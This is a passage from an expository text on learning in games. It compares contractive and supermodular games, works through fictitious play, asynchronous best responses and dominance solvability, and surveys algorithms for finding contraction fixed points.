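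The theorem has a near-converse. If play converges to m*, and every ball around m* contains a profile whose best response is not m*, then play satisfies the definition of adaptive best-response dynamics. For any T, if the players stay at m* from T on, the definition's condition holds. Otherwise, some round s ≥ T has a positive error. Some profile no farther from m* than m(s) then has a best response at a positive distance from m*, and since play converges, it eventually stays within that distance. For example, if both players in the linear game with α = 0.5 choose 1/t in round t whatever the other does, the condition holds with T′ = 2T.

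So the class contains paths on which no player responds to anything, and we cannot infer much about behaviour from membership in it. The theorem is useful because we can often tell from a rule's description whether it meets the definition, before we know whether it converges.

### How fast play converges

The factor ξ applies to each stretch from T_k to T_{k+1} rather than to each round, and the definition lets the stretches be as long as we like. Under the Cournot dynamic, a stretch is one round. Under k-period best response, it is k rounds, so with α = 0.5 and k = 5 the theorem's error bound halves every five rounds. The actual error shrinks somewhat faster. If both players start from the same action, it is eventually multiplied by 0.806 each round, which reduces it to about a third in five rounds.

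Fictitious play is much slower. Suppose that each player best responds to the average of all past profiles, and measure distances by a norm. After t rounds, the next profile is at most ξ times as far from m* as the average is, and it enters the new average with a weight of 1/(t + 1). The distance of the average from m* is therefore multiplied by at most

1 − (1 − ξ)/(t + 1).

The product of these factors falls like 1/t^(1−ξ). In the linear game with α = 0.5 and both players starting at 1, the bound is exact, and the average is about 1.13/√t after t rounds. After 100 rounds the average is still 0.11, while the error of the Cournot dynamic, which shrinks as 0.5^t, is about 10⁻³⁰. The total number of rounds must quadruple for the average to halve, so each halving takes longer than the one before.

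The table shows the number of rounds, not counting the first, until the action that players respond to falls below a tenth of its initial value. Both players start from the same positive action.

| Best-response slope α | Cournot | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 127 |
| 0.75 | 9 | about 14,000 |
| 0.9 | 22 | about 15 billion |

With a slope of 0.9, fictitious play converges too slowly to matter in practice, although the theorem guarantees convergence in every row. A negative slope can speed up convergence. With α = −0.5 and both players starting at 1, each response partly cancels past play, and the average falls to about 0.0006 after 100 rounds. But if the players start at 1 and −1, the average again falls only as 1/√t.

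Fictitious play can be similarly slow outside contractive games. For any whole number k ≥ 2, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono construct zero-sum games in which the gap to equilibrium shrinks only as t^(−1/k) (*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, 2026).

Rules that discount the past avoid the problem. *Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees* (Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2018) simulates contractive games in which 31 agents allocate resources and communicate only with their neighbours in a network. The distance to equilibrium fell exponentially under both learning rules tested. It fell faster when agents responded to a weighted average with three quarters of the weight on the last round than when they weighted the last ten rounds equally. It also fell faster in a densely connected random network than in a binary tree, where information takes longer to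 spread.

### When a player responds to a distribution

So far, players have responded to a single forecast, such as an average. Fictitious play in its usual form has them respond to the whole distribution of past actions, and contraction does not control such responses. Healy and Mathevet show this with a game in which two players choose actions between −1 and 1, and player i's payoff is

max{1 − |mᵢ − mⱼ/2|, 1 − ε − |mᵢ − 1|},

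where ε is small. A player who knows mⱼ earns 1 by playing mⱼ/2, so the game is contractive with ξ = 0.5 and its equilibrium is (0, 0). But the action 1 is safe: it earns 1 − ε whatever the other player does. A player who is unsure about mⱼ cannot match mⱼ/2 in every case, and prefers to give up ε.

Let ε = 0.01, and let both players start at 0.5. In round 2 each is certain that the other will play 0.5 again, and chooses 0.25. In round 3 each assigns probability one half to 0.5 and one half to 0.25. Any action between the two best responses, 0.25 and 0.125, now gives an average loss of 0.0625, so both players switch to the safe action, 1. They repeat it until round 64, when 1 makes up so much of the record that each is nearly certain the other will play it, and both choose the best response to 1, which is 0.5. The new 0.5 makes the record more varied, and the players return to the safe action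 for 24 rounds. From then on they play 0.5 once every 25 rounds and 1 in all the others, and never approach (0, 0).

Starting close to equilibrium avoids this. From 0.02, past play never varies enough to make the safe action worth 0.01, and fictitious play converges.

A short memory does not solve the problem. Sinha and Anastasopoulos define k-period best response as a response to the distribution of the last k actions, whereas in Healy's rule players respond to the average of those actions. With k = 2 and the same opening rounds of 0.5 and 0.25, players who respond to the average converge, while those who respond to the distribution end up repeating 1, 1, 0.5 forever.

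Healy and Mathevet remedy this by requiring payoffs to be concave in a player's own action. The payoff above is not concave because it has one peak at mⱼ/2 and another at 1. Suppose a player chooses a single number and has a concave payoff with a single best response to each profile. Take the best responses to all the profiles the player thinks possible. As the player's number increases, the payoff against each of these profiles rises until the number reaches the lowest of these best responses and falls once it passes the highest, so the expected payoff does too. The best response to the belief therefore lies between the two. This argument uses only the payoff's single peak against each profile, so concavity is a stronger condition than necessary when actions are single numbers.

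Fictitious play also keeps some weight on old rounds, so the convergence proof needs one more step. Suppose that actions lie in closed bounded intervals, payoffs are continuous and single-peaked, and every player's action stays within r of equilibrium from date T on. The best responses to this range lie within ξr of equilibrium. For any margin s > 0, an action at least ξr + s from equilibrium earns less against every profile in the range than the action at distance ξr on the same side, and the shortfall has a positive minimum. Eventually the rounds before T have too little weight to offset this shortfall, and play stays within ξr + s of equilibrium. With s = (1 − ξ)r/2, each stretch still multiplies the error bound by (1 + ξ)/2, which is below 1.

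When an action has several components, the best response to uncertainty can fall outside the range of the best responses to each case, even if the payoffs are concave. Suppose a player chooses x and y and considers two cases equally likely. In one, the payoff is −(x² + xy + y²), which is highest at (0, 0). In the other, it is −(x − 1)² − y², which is highest at (1, 0). Both payoffs are concave and both best responses have y = 0, but the best response to the uncertainty is about (0.53, −0.13). If the payoff is a sum of separate terms for each component, as in Healy and Mathevet's scheme for public goods, each component stays within the range because the argument for single numbers applies to it.

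### Players with different beliefs

ABR dynamics restrict the profile as a whole, but each player chooses only one part of it. If players form different beliefs, the profile can violate the definition even when every part is a reasonable response. Whether this can happen depends on the metric.

Take three players with the equilibrium (0, 0, 0) and these best responses:

- Player 1: 0.55(m₂ − m₃)
- Player 2: 0.55(m₃ − m₁)
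- Player 3: 0.55(m₁ − m₂)

The game is contractive in Euclidean distance, with a modulus of 0.55·√3, or about 0.95. But it fails the row test because the absolute slopes in each row sum to 1.1. Suppose the first three rounds of play are (1, 1, −1), (−1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1), and each player then best responds to one of these rounds, though not always the same one as the others.

| Round | Player 1 responds to | Player 2 responds to | Player 3 responds to | Resulting play |
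|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 2 | (1.1, 1.1, −1.1) |
| 5 | Round 3 | Round 2 | Round 3 | (−1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |
| 6 | Round 1 | Round 1 | Round 3 | (1.1, −1.1, 1.1) |

Rounds 4 to 6 repeat the opening rounds on a 10 percent larger scale. If the players continue this way, their actions exceed 10 by round 76, even though each action is an exact best response to a profile the players actually played at most five rounds earlier. If all three players had responded to the same earlier round as each other in each round, the error would have shrunk.

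Healy and Mathevet state that a rule is always an ABR dynamic if players best respond to some weighted average of the not-too-distant past. The example shows that this also requires either that all players use the same weights or that the game be contractive under a suitable metric.

The largest-difference metric is suitable. If β is a contraction under it, player i's best response to any profile within r of m* is within ξr of i's equilibrium action, whatever the other players believe. Every combination of such responses is then within ξr of m*, because a ball under this metric is a box, which restricts each player's action separately. This also holds if we first rescale the players' actions. A ball under straight-line distance is round, so it can contain every player's belief without containing the combination of their responses. This problem does not arise in Milgrom and Roberts's theorem,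 because its intervals are also boxes.

### Updating at different times

Outside the laboratory, players seldom all move at once, and news about one rival may arrive later than news about another. Computer scientists faced the same problem when they divided a calculation among several processors. If the processors don't wait for one another, each updates its own variable using the values it last received. Chazan and Miranker (1969) introduced such methods for linear equations in *Chaotic relaxation*. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), in a survey of later work, point out that the model also describes players who adapt their strategies asynchronously.

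In its most permissive form, the model assumes only that every player keeps revising, however rarely, and that every piece of information eventually goes out of use. Delays may vary and grow without limit. The general convergence theorem, which Bertsekas proved in 1983, requires a sequence of nested boxes that shrink to m*, with the best response to any profile in one box lying in the next.

The proof resembles that of Theorem 1. Suppose that from some date on, all actions and the information in use come from one box. Any player who revises after that date moves into their part of the next box, and later revisions keep them there. Once everyone has revised and the older information is out of use, all actions and information come from the next box. The argument relies on the sets being boxes because a player may combine one rival's action from Monday with another's from Friday. If both actions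 come from the same box, so does the combination. A Euclidean ball lacks this property. The ball of radius 1 around the origin contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not (1, 1), which combines the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other.

A contraction under the largest-difference metric, with or without rescaled actions, supplies the boxes, so play converges under any such timing. When best responses are linear, this condition is also necessary. Chazan and Miranker proved that linear iterations converge under every permitted timing exactly when all eigenvalues of the matrix of absolute slopes are below 1 in absolute value. The game passes the row test in some choice of units exactly when the same condition holds. In the three-player example the largest eigenvalue is 1.1, so play diverges under some timing.

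If each player chooses several numbers, we need the maximum only across players and can use straight-line distance within one player's action, because the player chooses all the components together. *Real and Complex Monotone Communication Games* (2012) uses such a norm to prove that asynchronous best responses converge. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (2017) applies the result to players in a network, whether they move together, in turn or at random times with delays. For games with random payoffs, *On Synchronous, Asynchronous, and Randomized Best-Response schemes for computing equilibria* (2017) shows that a cautious form of best response converges at a geometric rate, again assuming that the response contracts in the maximum norm.

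Even small steps can fail to converge when players act on old information. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis illustrate this with three processors that each take many small steps between exchanges. The same can happen with four Cournot firms. Suppose each firm moves one tenth of the way to its best response in every round. With current information, this is slow enough for play to converge. But if the firms see each other's outputs only once every n rounds, each gets close to its full best response to outdated figures between reports, and an error common to all four is multiplied by 2.5·0.9ⁿ − 1.5. This factor is −0.985 with a report every 15 rounds, so play still converges, but −1.04 with a report every 16 rounds, so the error grows.

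If the game does contract in the maximum norm, old information only slows convergence. When news takes D rounds to arrive, players who best respond to it in every round multiply the error bound by ξ every D + 1 rounds, just as if they had waited for the news before each move. *Convergence Rate and Termination of Asynchronous Iterative Algorithms* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1989) shows that players who adjust gradually converge more slowly if they wait. By the paper's formula, with ξ = 0.5 and D = 4, players who move a tenth of the way to their best responses in every round need about 110 rounds to cut the error to one hundredth. Players who wait for news before each step need about 450, and players with current information need 90.

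Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis also consider skipping updates that are too small to be worth making. In a game, this means that players keep their action whenever it is within ε of the best response. Play may then never stop, even if the original process converges. In their example, recast as a game, two players cycle as long as a third player's action is above some threshold. Normally that action falls to zero and the cycling ends, but if the third player stops adjusting just above the threshold, the cycling continues forever. A contraction in the maximum norm rules this out, and play stops after finitely many changes at a profile within ε/(1 − ξ) of m*.

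## How the two properties and the two classes of learning rules compare

Supermodularity restricts the direction in which best responses move, and contraction restricts how far they move. Neither restriction implies the other. The linear game with α = 2 is supermodular but not contractive under any metric, because it has three equilibria and a contractive game has at most one.

A game with three players can be contractive but not supermodular. Suppose each player chooses an action between −100 and 100, and each player's best response is minus one quarter of the sum of the other two actions. The absolute slopes in each row sum to 1/2, so the game passes the row test. As in three-firm Cournot competition, reversing the order on some players' actions does not make the game supermodular, because at least two of the three players still share an order and the slopes between those two stay negative.

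More generally, reversing one player's order changes the sign of every slope involving that player, including two slopes in any loop that passes through that player. Reversals can therefore remove all the negative slopes only if every loop contains an even number of them. In a two-player game where player 1's slope is 0.5 and player 2's is −0.5, the loop from 1 to 2 and back contains one negative slope, so no reversal makes the game supermodular, even though it is contractive.

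The comparison also depends on which metrics we allow. Suppose two players choose actions between 0 and 1 and each has the payoff −(mᵢ − 0.9mⱼ²)². The game is supermodular, and its only equilibrium is (0, 0). But the best responses to 1 and 0.9 are 0.9 and 0.729, which are farther apart than 1 and 0.9. The best-response functions are so steep there that the game is not contractive under any norm. By Meyers's converse to Banach's theorem, however, it is contractive under some less familiar metric. The same is true of every supermodular game with one equilibrium, closed bounded intervals of actions and continuous, single-valued best responses, because the sequences h(k) and l(k) bound Cournot play from every starting point and both converge to the equilibrium. The two properties therefore differ sharply only if we fix the metric in advance, and from here on "contractive" means contractive under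 a norm.

### Adaptive learning in general games

Both properties can make a game dominance solvable, meaning that repeatedly deleting dominated actions leaves a single profile. In *Adaptive and sophisticated learning in normal form games*, Milgrom and Roberts show that play in such games converges under a large class of learning rules. Their proof requires neither an order on actions nor a limit on slopes. It applies to games with continuous payoffs and compact action sets, such as finite sets and closed bounded intervals.

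A player's choices are *consistent with adaptive learning* if, for every ε > 0 and every date T, there is a later date T′ such that, from T′ on, no alternative, pure or mixed, would earn at least ε more than the player's choice against everything the others have played since T. In other words, the player eventually chooses nearly best responses to forecasts that give almost no weight to actions the others abandoned long ago.

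The definition resembles condition A6, but it doesn't automatically permit every action between two justified ones, since "between" has no meaning without an order. It also allows small losses, which removes the difficulty of fitting fictitious play to a strict reading of A6. In the example where player 2 opens with 80 and then always plays 0, choosing 40/(t − 1) reduces player 1's payoff by only the square of that number, which eventually falls below any ε.

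In a finite game, players who learn adaptively eventually use only serially undominated actions. Suppose that from some date on they use only actions that survive k rounds of deletion. An action deleted in round k + 1 earns less than some alternative against all the surviving actions, and because the game is finite, the shortfall is at least some δ > 0. A player who tolerates only losses below δ must eventually stop using that action. With a continuum of actions, play approaches the serially undominated set but may never enter it. Milgrom and Roberts credit Gul with an independent 1988 result that, in finite games, the long-run behaviour of a large class of adaptive players is rationalizable.

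*Sophisticated* learning also allows players to use what they know about each other's payoffs. A player's forecast may include actions that nobody has played recently, if those actions would be sensible responses to recent play, to other players' sensible responses, and so on. The deletion argument still works, because sensible responses to surviving actions also survive. The theorem therefore covers a group in which one firm averages past prices while another works out what its rivals will do next.

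Milgrom and Roberts also characterise the paths that converge. If play converges to a profile m*, it is consistent with adaptive learning if and only if m* is a pure Nash equilibrium:

1. Suppose m* is an equilibrium. Late in the process, each player's action is close to their part of m*, and so are the others' recent actions. By continuity, the player can gain almost nothing by switching.
2. Suppose m* is not an equilibrium. Some player could then gain, say, 2ε by deviating from it. Once play is close enough to m*, the same deviation gains more than ε against all recent play, which adaptive learning rules out.

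In a dominance-solvable game, play therefore converges to the equilibrium if and only if it is consistent with adaptive learning. The "only if" direction has the same weakness as the near-converse for adaptive best-response (ABR) dynamics, because it also covers players who approach the equilibrium without responding to anything.

### When a contractive game is dominance solvable

A supermodular game with one equilibrium is dominance solvable by Milgrom and Roberts's Theorem 5. Contractive games need further conditions. Suppose that each player chooses a number from a closed bounded interval, that best responses contract in the largest-difference metric, and that payoffs are *strictly quasi-concave* in the player's own action. The last condition means that the payoff rises strictly until the action reaches the best response and falls strictly beyond it. The proof shrinks a box around the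 equilibrium m*:

1. Because actions are bounded, all profiles lie in a box that extends some distance r from m* in every direction.
2. By contraction, player i's best response to any profile in this box is within ξr of i's equilibrium action.
3. Consider an action z that lies more than ξr above i's equilibrium action, and let a be the action exactly ξr above it. Against every profile in the box, the best response is at or below a. Moving from a up to z therefore takes player i farther past the peak, so a earns strictly more than z and dominates it. The same argument applies below the equilibrium.
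4. All surviving actions now lie in a box that extends only ξr from m*. Further rounds shrink it to ξ²r, ξ³r and so on, and only m* survives them all.

In the three-player game with slopes of −1/4, the range of surviving actions halves each round, from ±100 to ±50, ±25 and then ±12.5. In the three-firm Cournot game, where the slopes are −1/2, deletion stops after one round.

This argument follows an approach that goes back to Moulin's 1984 paper on smooth games such as Cournot competition. Zimper's *Dominance-Solvable Lattice Games* combines Moulin's approach with that of Milgrom and Roberts by studying action sets that have both an order and a metric. It derives necessary and sufficient conditions for dominance solvability and applies them to Cournot oligopoly with any number of firms and to auctions in which bidders are optimistic or pessimistic about an allocation rule they don't fully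 know.

The result can fail if the contraction holds only in Euclidean distance. Suppose the three players whose best responses are 0.55(m₂ − m₃), 0.55(m₃ − m₁) and 0.55(m₁ − m₂) must now choose actions between −1 and 1, and each loses the squared distance from these targets. The targets range from −1.1 to 1.1, so every available action is a best response to some profile, and deletion removes none of them. Play can also cycle forever through the three opening profiles if the players open and respond to different past rounds as in the earlier example, because the limits on actions stop the expansion that occurred there. Each choice is an exact best response to a recent profile, so this play is consistent with adaptive learning.

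Rising best responses alone do not make a game supermodular, because supermodularity also restricts payoffs. In Healy and Mathevet's safe-action game, best responses rise with slope 1/2 and contract in every usual metric, but the safe action 1 gives payoffs a second peak. Raising one's action from 0.5 to 1 changes the payoff by +0.49 if the other player chooses 0, but by −0.01 if the other player chooses 1, so payoffs do not have increasing differences. Because the gain changes sign, no increasing transformation of payoffs can give them increasing differences.

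The safe-action game is not dominance solvable either. The action 0.5 is the best response to 1, and 1 is the best response to a player who is equally likely to choose 0.5 or 1. Both actions therefore survive every round of deletion, as does the equilibrium action 0. Fictitious play in this game ended up cycling between 0.5 and 1.

### Linear games

If best responses are linear and payoffs are the usual squared penalties, we can say exactly which games are dominance solvable. Suppose actions lie in bounded intervals with the equilibrium inside them, and let T be the matrix of absolute slopes of the best responses. If the surviving actions of each player j span an interval of width wⱼ, the next round of elimination leaves player i an interval no wider than the sum of Tᵢⱼwⱼ over all j. These widths shrink to zero if all eigenvalues of T are below 1 in absolute value.

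Otherwise, T has an eigenvalue of at least 1 with a nonnegative eigenvector w. In a small box around the equilibrium with sides proportional to the components of w, every action is a best response to some profile in the box, so iterated deletion never removes any of them. A linear game of this kind is therefore dominance solvable exactly when it passes the row test in some choice of units. By Chazan and Miranker's theorem, asynchronous best responses converge under every permitted timing exactly when the same condition holds.

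If all the slopes are nonnegative and the largest eigenvalue of T is at least 1, Cournot play that starts slightly above the equilibrium in the direction w never falls, and it converges to a second equilibrium. A linear supermodular game therefore has only one equilibrium exactly when it is contractive in some units. This equivalence does not extend to curved best responses in general, as the game with best response 0.9x² shows, but a local version holds in the games Hefti considers. In these games, a player's payoff depends on the others only through the sum of actions, and best responses do not fall at an equilibrium. Uniqueness, local stability and a local form of dominance solvability are then equivalent.

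### When all best responses fall

Games with *strategic substitutes*, in which every best response falls as others' actions rise, are not supermodular in their natural order. We can still bound what survives deletion. In each round, the best response to the lowest remaining profile gives the new upper bound, and the best response to the highest gives the new lower bound. If the best-response map β is continuous, the bounds converge to two profiles l and h with β(l) = h and β(h) = l, so both are fixed points of β applied twice.

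*A fixed point characterization of the dominance-solvability of lattice games* (Zimper, 2007) shows that a game with strategic substitutes is dominance solvable if and only if β applied twice has only one fixed point. If it has only one, l and h must coincide. If it has another, play can alternate between that profile and its best response, or stay at a second equilibrium. Each action used there is a best response to the others' actions, so none is deleted. With strategic complements, it is enough to count the fixed points of β itself, which are the equilibria. In the three-firm Cournot game, β has one fixed point, where each firm produces 3. But the best response to zero output is 6 each, and the best response to 6 each is zero, so β applied twice has another fixed point and the game is not dominance solvable.

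Roy and Sabarwal (2012), in *Characterizing stability properties in games with strategic substitutes*, prove that if Cournot play from the lowest or the highest profile converges to an equilibrium, then the game is dominance solvable and every adaptive dynamic converges to the same equilibrium. Checking one path of play is therefore enough. Cournot play from the lowest profile alternates between lower and upper bounds on the strategies that survive iterated elimination of dominated strategies, so if it converges, the two bounds converge to the same profile.

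For example, suppose each of the three Cournot firms has a marginal cost equal to its own output. Its best response is then one third of the difference between 12 and the other firms' total output. Starting from zero, each firm produces 4, 1.33, 3.11, 1.93 and 2.72 in successive rounds, and its output converges to 2.4. This calculation alone shows that fictitious play, five-period best response and every other adaptive dynamic also converge there.

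The test does not extend to games in which some slopes are positive and others negative. In the three-player game with slopes of ±0.55, the lowest profile is (−1, −1, −1). Cournot play from that profile reaches the equilibrium (0, 0, 0) in one step because all the differences between actions are zero, but adaptive play from other starting points can cycle forever.

### Which class of learning rules is larger

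Sinha and Anastasopoulos argue briefly for designing contractive games. They call contraction "more stringent than supermodularity" and conclude that the class of ABR dynamics is broader than Milgrom and Roberts's class of adaptive dynamics. This matters to them because their agents do not know each other's payoffs and have to learn the equilibrium from play, so a design is more robust if more learning rules converge.

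The premise is false, since the game with slopes of −1/4 is contractive but not supermodular. Even if it were true, the conclusion would not follow, because each class of learning rules has its own condition on how play responds to history, and we cannot infer which condition is weaker from a restriction on games.

Nevertheless, the conclusion is true in games that have both properties. Suppose a supermodular game contracts in the largest-difference metric, and let r be the greatest distance from m* in recent play. The profile of each player's lowest recent action and the profile of each player's highest are both within r of m*, because distance in this metric is the largest difference for any one player. Let ρ be the radius of the smallest ball around m* that contains the best responses to all profiles within r. Condition A6 requires each player's next action to lie between their best responses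 to the lowest and highest profiles. Both best responses are within ρ of the player's equilibrium action, so the next action is too. The next profile is therefore within ρ of m*, as the definition of ABR dynamics requires, with the same T and T′.

The box argument also works without rising best responses if the game contracts in this metric and each player chooses a single number, with a payoff strictly quasi-concave in that number. It works because an undominated response then lies between the lowest and highest best responses to the range of recent play.

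In other norms, every adaptive dynamic in a supermodular contractive game is still an ABR dynamic, but for a less informative reason. All adaptive dynamics converge to m* by Theorem 8, and nearly every path that converges to m* is an ABR dynamic. The exceptions occur only in games where all profiles close to m* have m* as their best response. In those games adaptive players eventually play m* exactly, so their paths are ABR dynamics too.

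The reverse inclusion fails even in the linear game with α = 0.5. Suppose player 1 chooses −1/t and player 2 chooses 1/t in round t. The distance to equilibrium halves whenever t doubles, so this is an ABR dynamic. But it violates A6, which requires player 1's actions to be positive because player 2's recent actions are all positive.

In games that lack at least one of the two properties, adaptive dynamics need not be ABR dynamics. The three-player game with slopes of ±0.55 is contractive in Euclidean distance, but its cycle satisfies A6 and never converges, so it cannot be an ABR dynamic. In the safe-action game, which contracts in the largest-difference metric too, the cycle of fictitious play also satisfies A6, again because each of the cycle's two actions is undominated against recent play. The definition of ABR dynamics refers to a unique m*, so it does not apply to supermodular games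 with several equilibria.

### What each property offers

The table compares what we can conclude if we know only that a game has one of the properties.

| | Supermodular | Contractive |
|---|---|---|
| Number of equilibria | At least one, with a largest and a smallest | Exactly one |
| Action sets | Complete lattices, such as finite sets or closed bounded intervals | Complete metric spaces, which may be unbounded |
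| Best responses | May not fall, but may be steep, jump or have several values | May rise or fall, but must be single-valued and limited in size |
| Where learning leads | Between the extreme equilibria, for adaptive dynamics | To the equilibrium, for ABR dynamics |
| Speed | No general rate, even for Cournot play | Error shrinks by a factor of ξ per round for Cournot play, and per stretch for other ABR dynamics |
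| Players who are unsure what others will do | Covered | Covered if actions are single numbers and payoffs have a single peak |
| Players who hold different beliefs | Covered | Covered if the game contracts in the largest-difference metric, with or without rescaling |
| Change in a parameter | Gives the direction in which the extreme equilibria move | Limits how far the equilibrium moves |

The limit in the last row is the error bound for nearly contractive games. If a change in costs or tastes moves the best response to every profile by at most δ, the equilibrium moves by at most δ/(1 − ξ).

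We cannot tell from contraction alone which way the equilibrium will move. If player 1's target in the game with slopes of −1/4 rises by 1, the equilibrium moves from (0, 0, 0) to about (1.11, −0.22, −0.22). The other two players lower their actions, which could not happen under either theorem on supermodular games. The move is well within the bound, which is 2 when ξ = 0.5.

If a game has both properties, we get both kinds of prediction. In the price duopoly, where ξ = 0.25, an increase of 3 in firm 1's unit cost raises its best response by 1.5. Supermodularity implies that neither firm's price falls, and contraction implies that neither price rises by more than 1.5/0.75 = 2. Firm 1's price actually rises by 1.6 and firm 2's by 0.4.

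### Economic games with both properties

Price competition with logit demand has both properties. Firm i's market share sᵢ is proportional to kᵢe^(−λpᵢ), where kᵢ measures the appeal of its product, pᵢ is its price and λ > 0 measures how strongly buyers react to prices. The game is supermodular when profits are replaced by their logarithms, and the dominant-diagonal condition that Milgrom and Roberts use to prove uniqueness also gives a contraction with a simple modulus.

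Let cᵢ be firm i's unit cost. The logarithm of its profit has a mixed derivative of λ²sᵢsⱼ with respect to pᵢ and pⱼ, and a second derivative in its own price of −1/(pᵢ − cᵢ)² − λ²sᵢ(1 − sᵢ). The first-order condition for the best price is 1/(pᵢ − cᵢ) = λ(1 − sᵢ). Substituting this into the second derivative reduces it to −λ²(1 − sᵢ), so the slope of firm i's best response with respect to pⱼ is

sᵢsⱼ/(1 − sᵢ).

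The rivals' shares add up to 1 − sᵢ, so the slopes in row i add up to sᵢ. If all its rivals raise their prices by the same small amount, a firm with a 30 percent share raises its own price by 30 percent of that amount. The game therefore contracts as long as no best-responding firm can come arbitrarily close to taking the whole market. A ceiling on prices ensures this. Without one, a firm whose rivals charge ever higher prices would approach a share of 1, and so would the sum of its slopes.

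With two identical firms, no costs, λ = 1 and a price ceiling of 5, a firm's best response to a price of 5 is 3.93. At that price it serves about 75 percent of the market, so ξ is about 0.75. Starting from (5, 5), Cournot play lowers both prices to 3.93, 3.16, 2.65, 2.35 and 2.18, toward the equilibrium price of 2, where the best response has slope 1/2. With n identical firms, the row sum at equilibrium is 1/n, so prices settle faster when there are more competitors, unlike quantities in the Cournot game with constant marginal costs.

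Milgrom and Roberts's arms race is another example if each additional weapon costs more than the last. Two countries choose levels of arms x and y, and the first country's payoff is B(x − y) − C(x), where B is strictly concave. Its best response has the slope |B″|/(|B″| + C″), which lies between 0 and 1 if C″ is positive. Each country then increases its arms when the other does, but by less.

*Global games*, which Carlsson and van Damme introduced, give players slightly noisy private information about a payoff parameter. This noise can turn a game with several equilibria into one with a single equilibrium. Suppose two players decide whether to invest. Investing earns θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not, while staying out earns 0. If both players know θ and it lies between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which both invest and another in which neither does.

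Now suppose that each player sees only θ plus an independent normal error with standard deviation σ, that all values of θ are equally likely beforehand, and that each player invests if their signal is above a cutoff. Against a player with cutoff k′, the best cutoff k satisfies

k = Φ((k′ − k)/(σ√2)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The right-hand side is the probability that the other player stays out, given a signal of k. Differentiating shows that k rises with k′, with a slope of at most 1/(1 + 2σ√π). The game in cutoffs is therefore both supermodular and contractive, and its only equilibrium has both cutoffs at 1/2.

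The contraction weakens as the signals become more precise. With σ = 0.1, the bound on the slope is 0.74, and Cournot play needs at most 16 rounds to cut the error in the cutoffs to one hundredth of its initial size. With σ = 0.01, the bound is 0.966, and the maximum rises to 133 rounds. Very precise signals still select a unique equilibrium, but they give less assurance that players will find it quickly.

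*Monotone Global Games* (Hoffmann and Sabarwal, 2018) extends the method to finite games with strategic complements, strategic substitutes or any combination of the two. The result uses dominance solvability as the solution concept, so it does not require all best responses to rise with other players' actions.

### Computing an equilibrium

Computer scientists have asked how much each property helps a program find an equilibrium. The program can query a function f from [0, 1]^d to itself. For a game, it submits a profile of d actions and receives the best responses to it. It must find a profile that differs from its best responses by at most ε in each coordinate. If f contracts by a factor ξ in the largest-difference metric, such a profile is within ε/(1 − ξ) of the equilibrium. Repeatedly applying f works, but the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ξ), which is impractical when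 ξ is extremely close to 1.

Such functions arise in Shapley's stochastic games, in which two opponents move between states and discount future payoffs. A fixed point gives the value of the game in each state. Raising the assumed values of future states never lowers today's values, and raises them by at most the discount factor times the largest increase. The function is therefore both monotone, like best responses in a supermodular game, and a contraction.

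*Monotone Contractions* (Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues, 2024) studies functions that are both monotone and contractive. In three dimensions, the paper's algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to log(1/ε), compared with (log(1/ε))² for functions that are only monotone. In d dimensions, the number grows like (log(1/ε))^⌈d/3⌉, and each step takes polynomial time. When the paper appeared, this exponent was lower than those of the best algorithms with polynomial-time steps for functions with only one of the properties.

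Having both properties also makes it easier to recognise the smallest fixed point. Rounding a monotone contraction to a grid can create several fixed points, and Batziou and colleagues give a polynomial-time test of whether a given one is the smallest. For functions that are only monotone, the same problem is coNP-complete even in one dimension, so it has no polynomial-time test unless P = NP.

Algorithms that use only contraction have since improved a great deal. Chen, Li and Yannakakis had already shown that a number of queries proportional to d·log(1/ε) is enough, however close ξ is to 1, but their algorithm chose each query by brute force, which could take time exponential in d. Their *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026) shortens this computation and shows how to combine algorithms for a and b dimensions into one for a + b dimensions. The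 combined algorithm fixes the last b actions, solves for the other a, and uses the result to choose the next b actions to try. To keep its answers consistent, it confines each partial solution to a box determined by the earlier ones. This relies on the fact that boxes all share a point if every two of them overlap.

Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, reduce the total running time to log(1/ε) raised to a power proportional to (log d)², again without assuming monotonicity. Their algorithm keeps a cube that contains the equilibrium and shortens every side by an eighth in each iteration. For each action, it only has to decide which of two opposite faces it can safely move inwards. Iterated deletion also shrinks a box around the equilibrium, but by a factor of ξ, so it makes almost no progress when ξ is close to 1. According to Soleymani and Farina,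 the algorithms that OpenAI released at about the same time for mean-payoff games, a related family, exploit monotonicity.

Soleymani and Farina cite a lower bound by Chen, Gao and colleagues for functions that are only monotone. On a d-dimensional grid with n points per side, the number of queries needed to find a fixed point grows at least as fast as log n raised to a power proportional to log d. This holds even for randomised algorithms and when the fixed point is unique. In high dimensions, a contraction requires fewer queries. Therefore, although every adaptive dynamic converges in a supermodular game with one equilibrium, solving it by querying best responses can be harder than solving a contractive game of the same size.

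## Fictitious play, noisy best responses and evolutionary dynamics

In a finite supermodular game, Theorem 8 confines fictitious play to the range between the smallest and largest equilibria. If there are several equilibria, the theorem does not establish whether the players' beliefs settle at one of them. Krishna conjectured that they always do. Berger (2010) reports in *The convergence of fictitious play in games with strategic complementarities* that nobody had yet found a proof or a counterexample. The known convergence results need either an extra condition on payoffs or noise in the players' choices.

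### Fictitious play with several equilibria

Krishna proved in an unpublished 1992 paper that fictitious play converges in two-player games with strategic complementarities and *diminishing returns*, meaning that each step up in a player's action adds less to the payoff than the step before. The proof assumes that indifferent players choose their highest best response. The result needs some assumption of this kind, because Monderer and Sela later found a game with two actions per player that meets Krishna's other conditions but in which fictitious play fails to converge if players break ties differently.

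Berger (2008), in *Learning in Games with Strategic Complementarities Revisited*, replaced the tie-breaking rule with a condition on payoffs and weakened the complementarity condition. Fictitious play approaches equilibrium in every two-player game that meets four conditions:

- **Ordered actions.** Each player has finitely many actions, numbered from lowest to highest.
- **Ordinal complementarities.** If a higher action earns more than a lower one against some action of the opponent, it also does so against every higher action of the opponent.
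- **Diminishing returns.** Each step up adds strictly less than the previous one, whatever the opponent plays.
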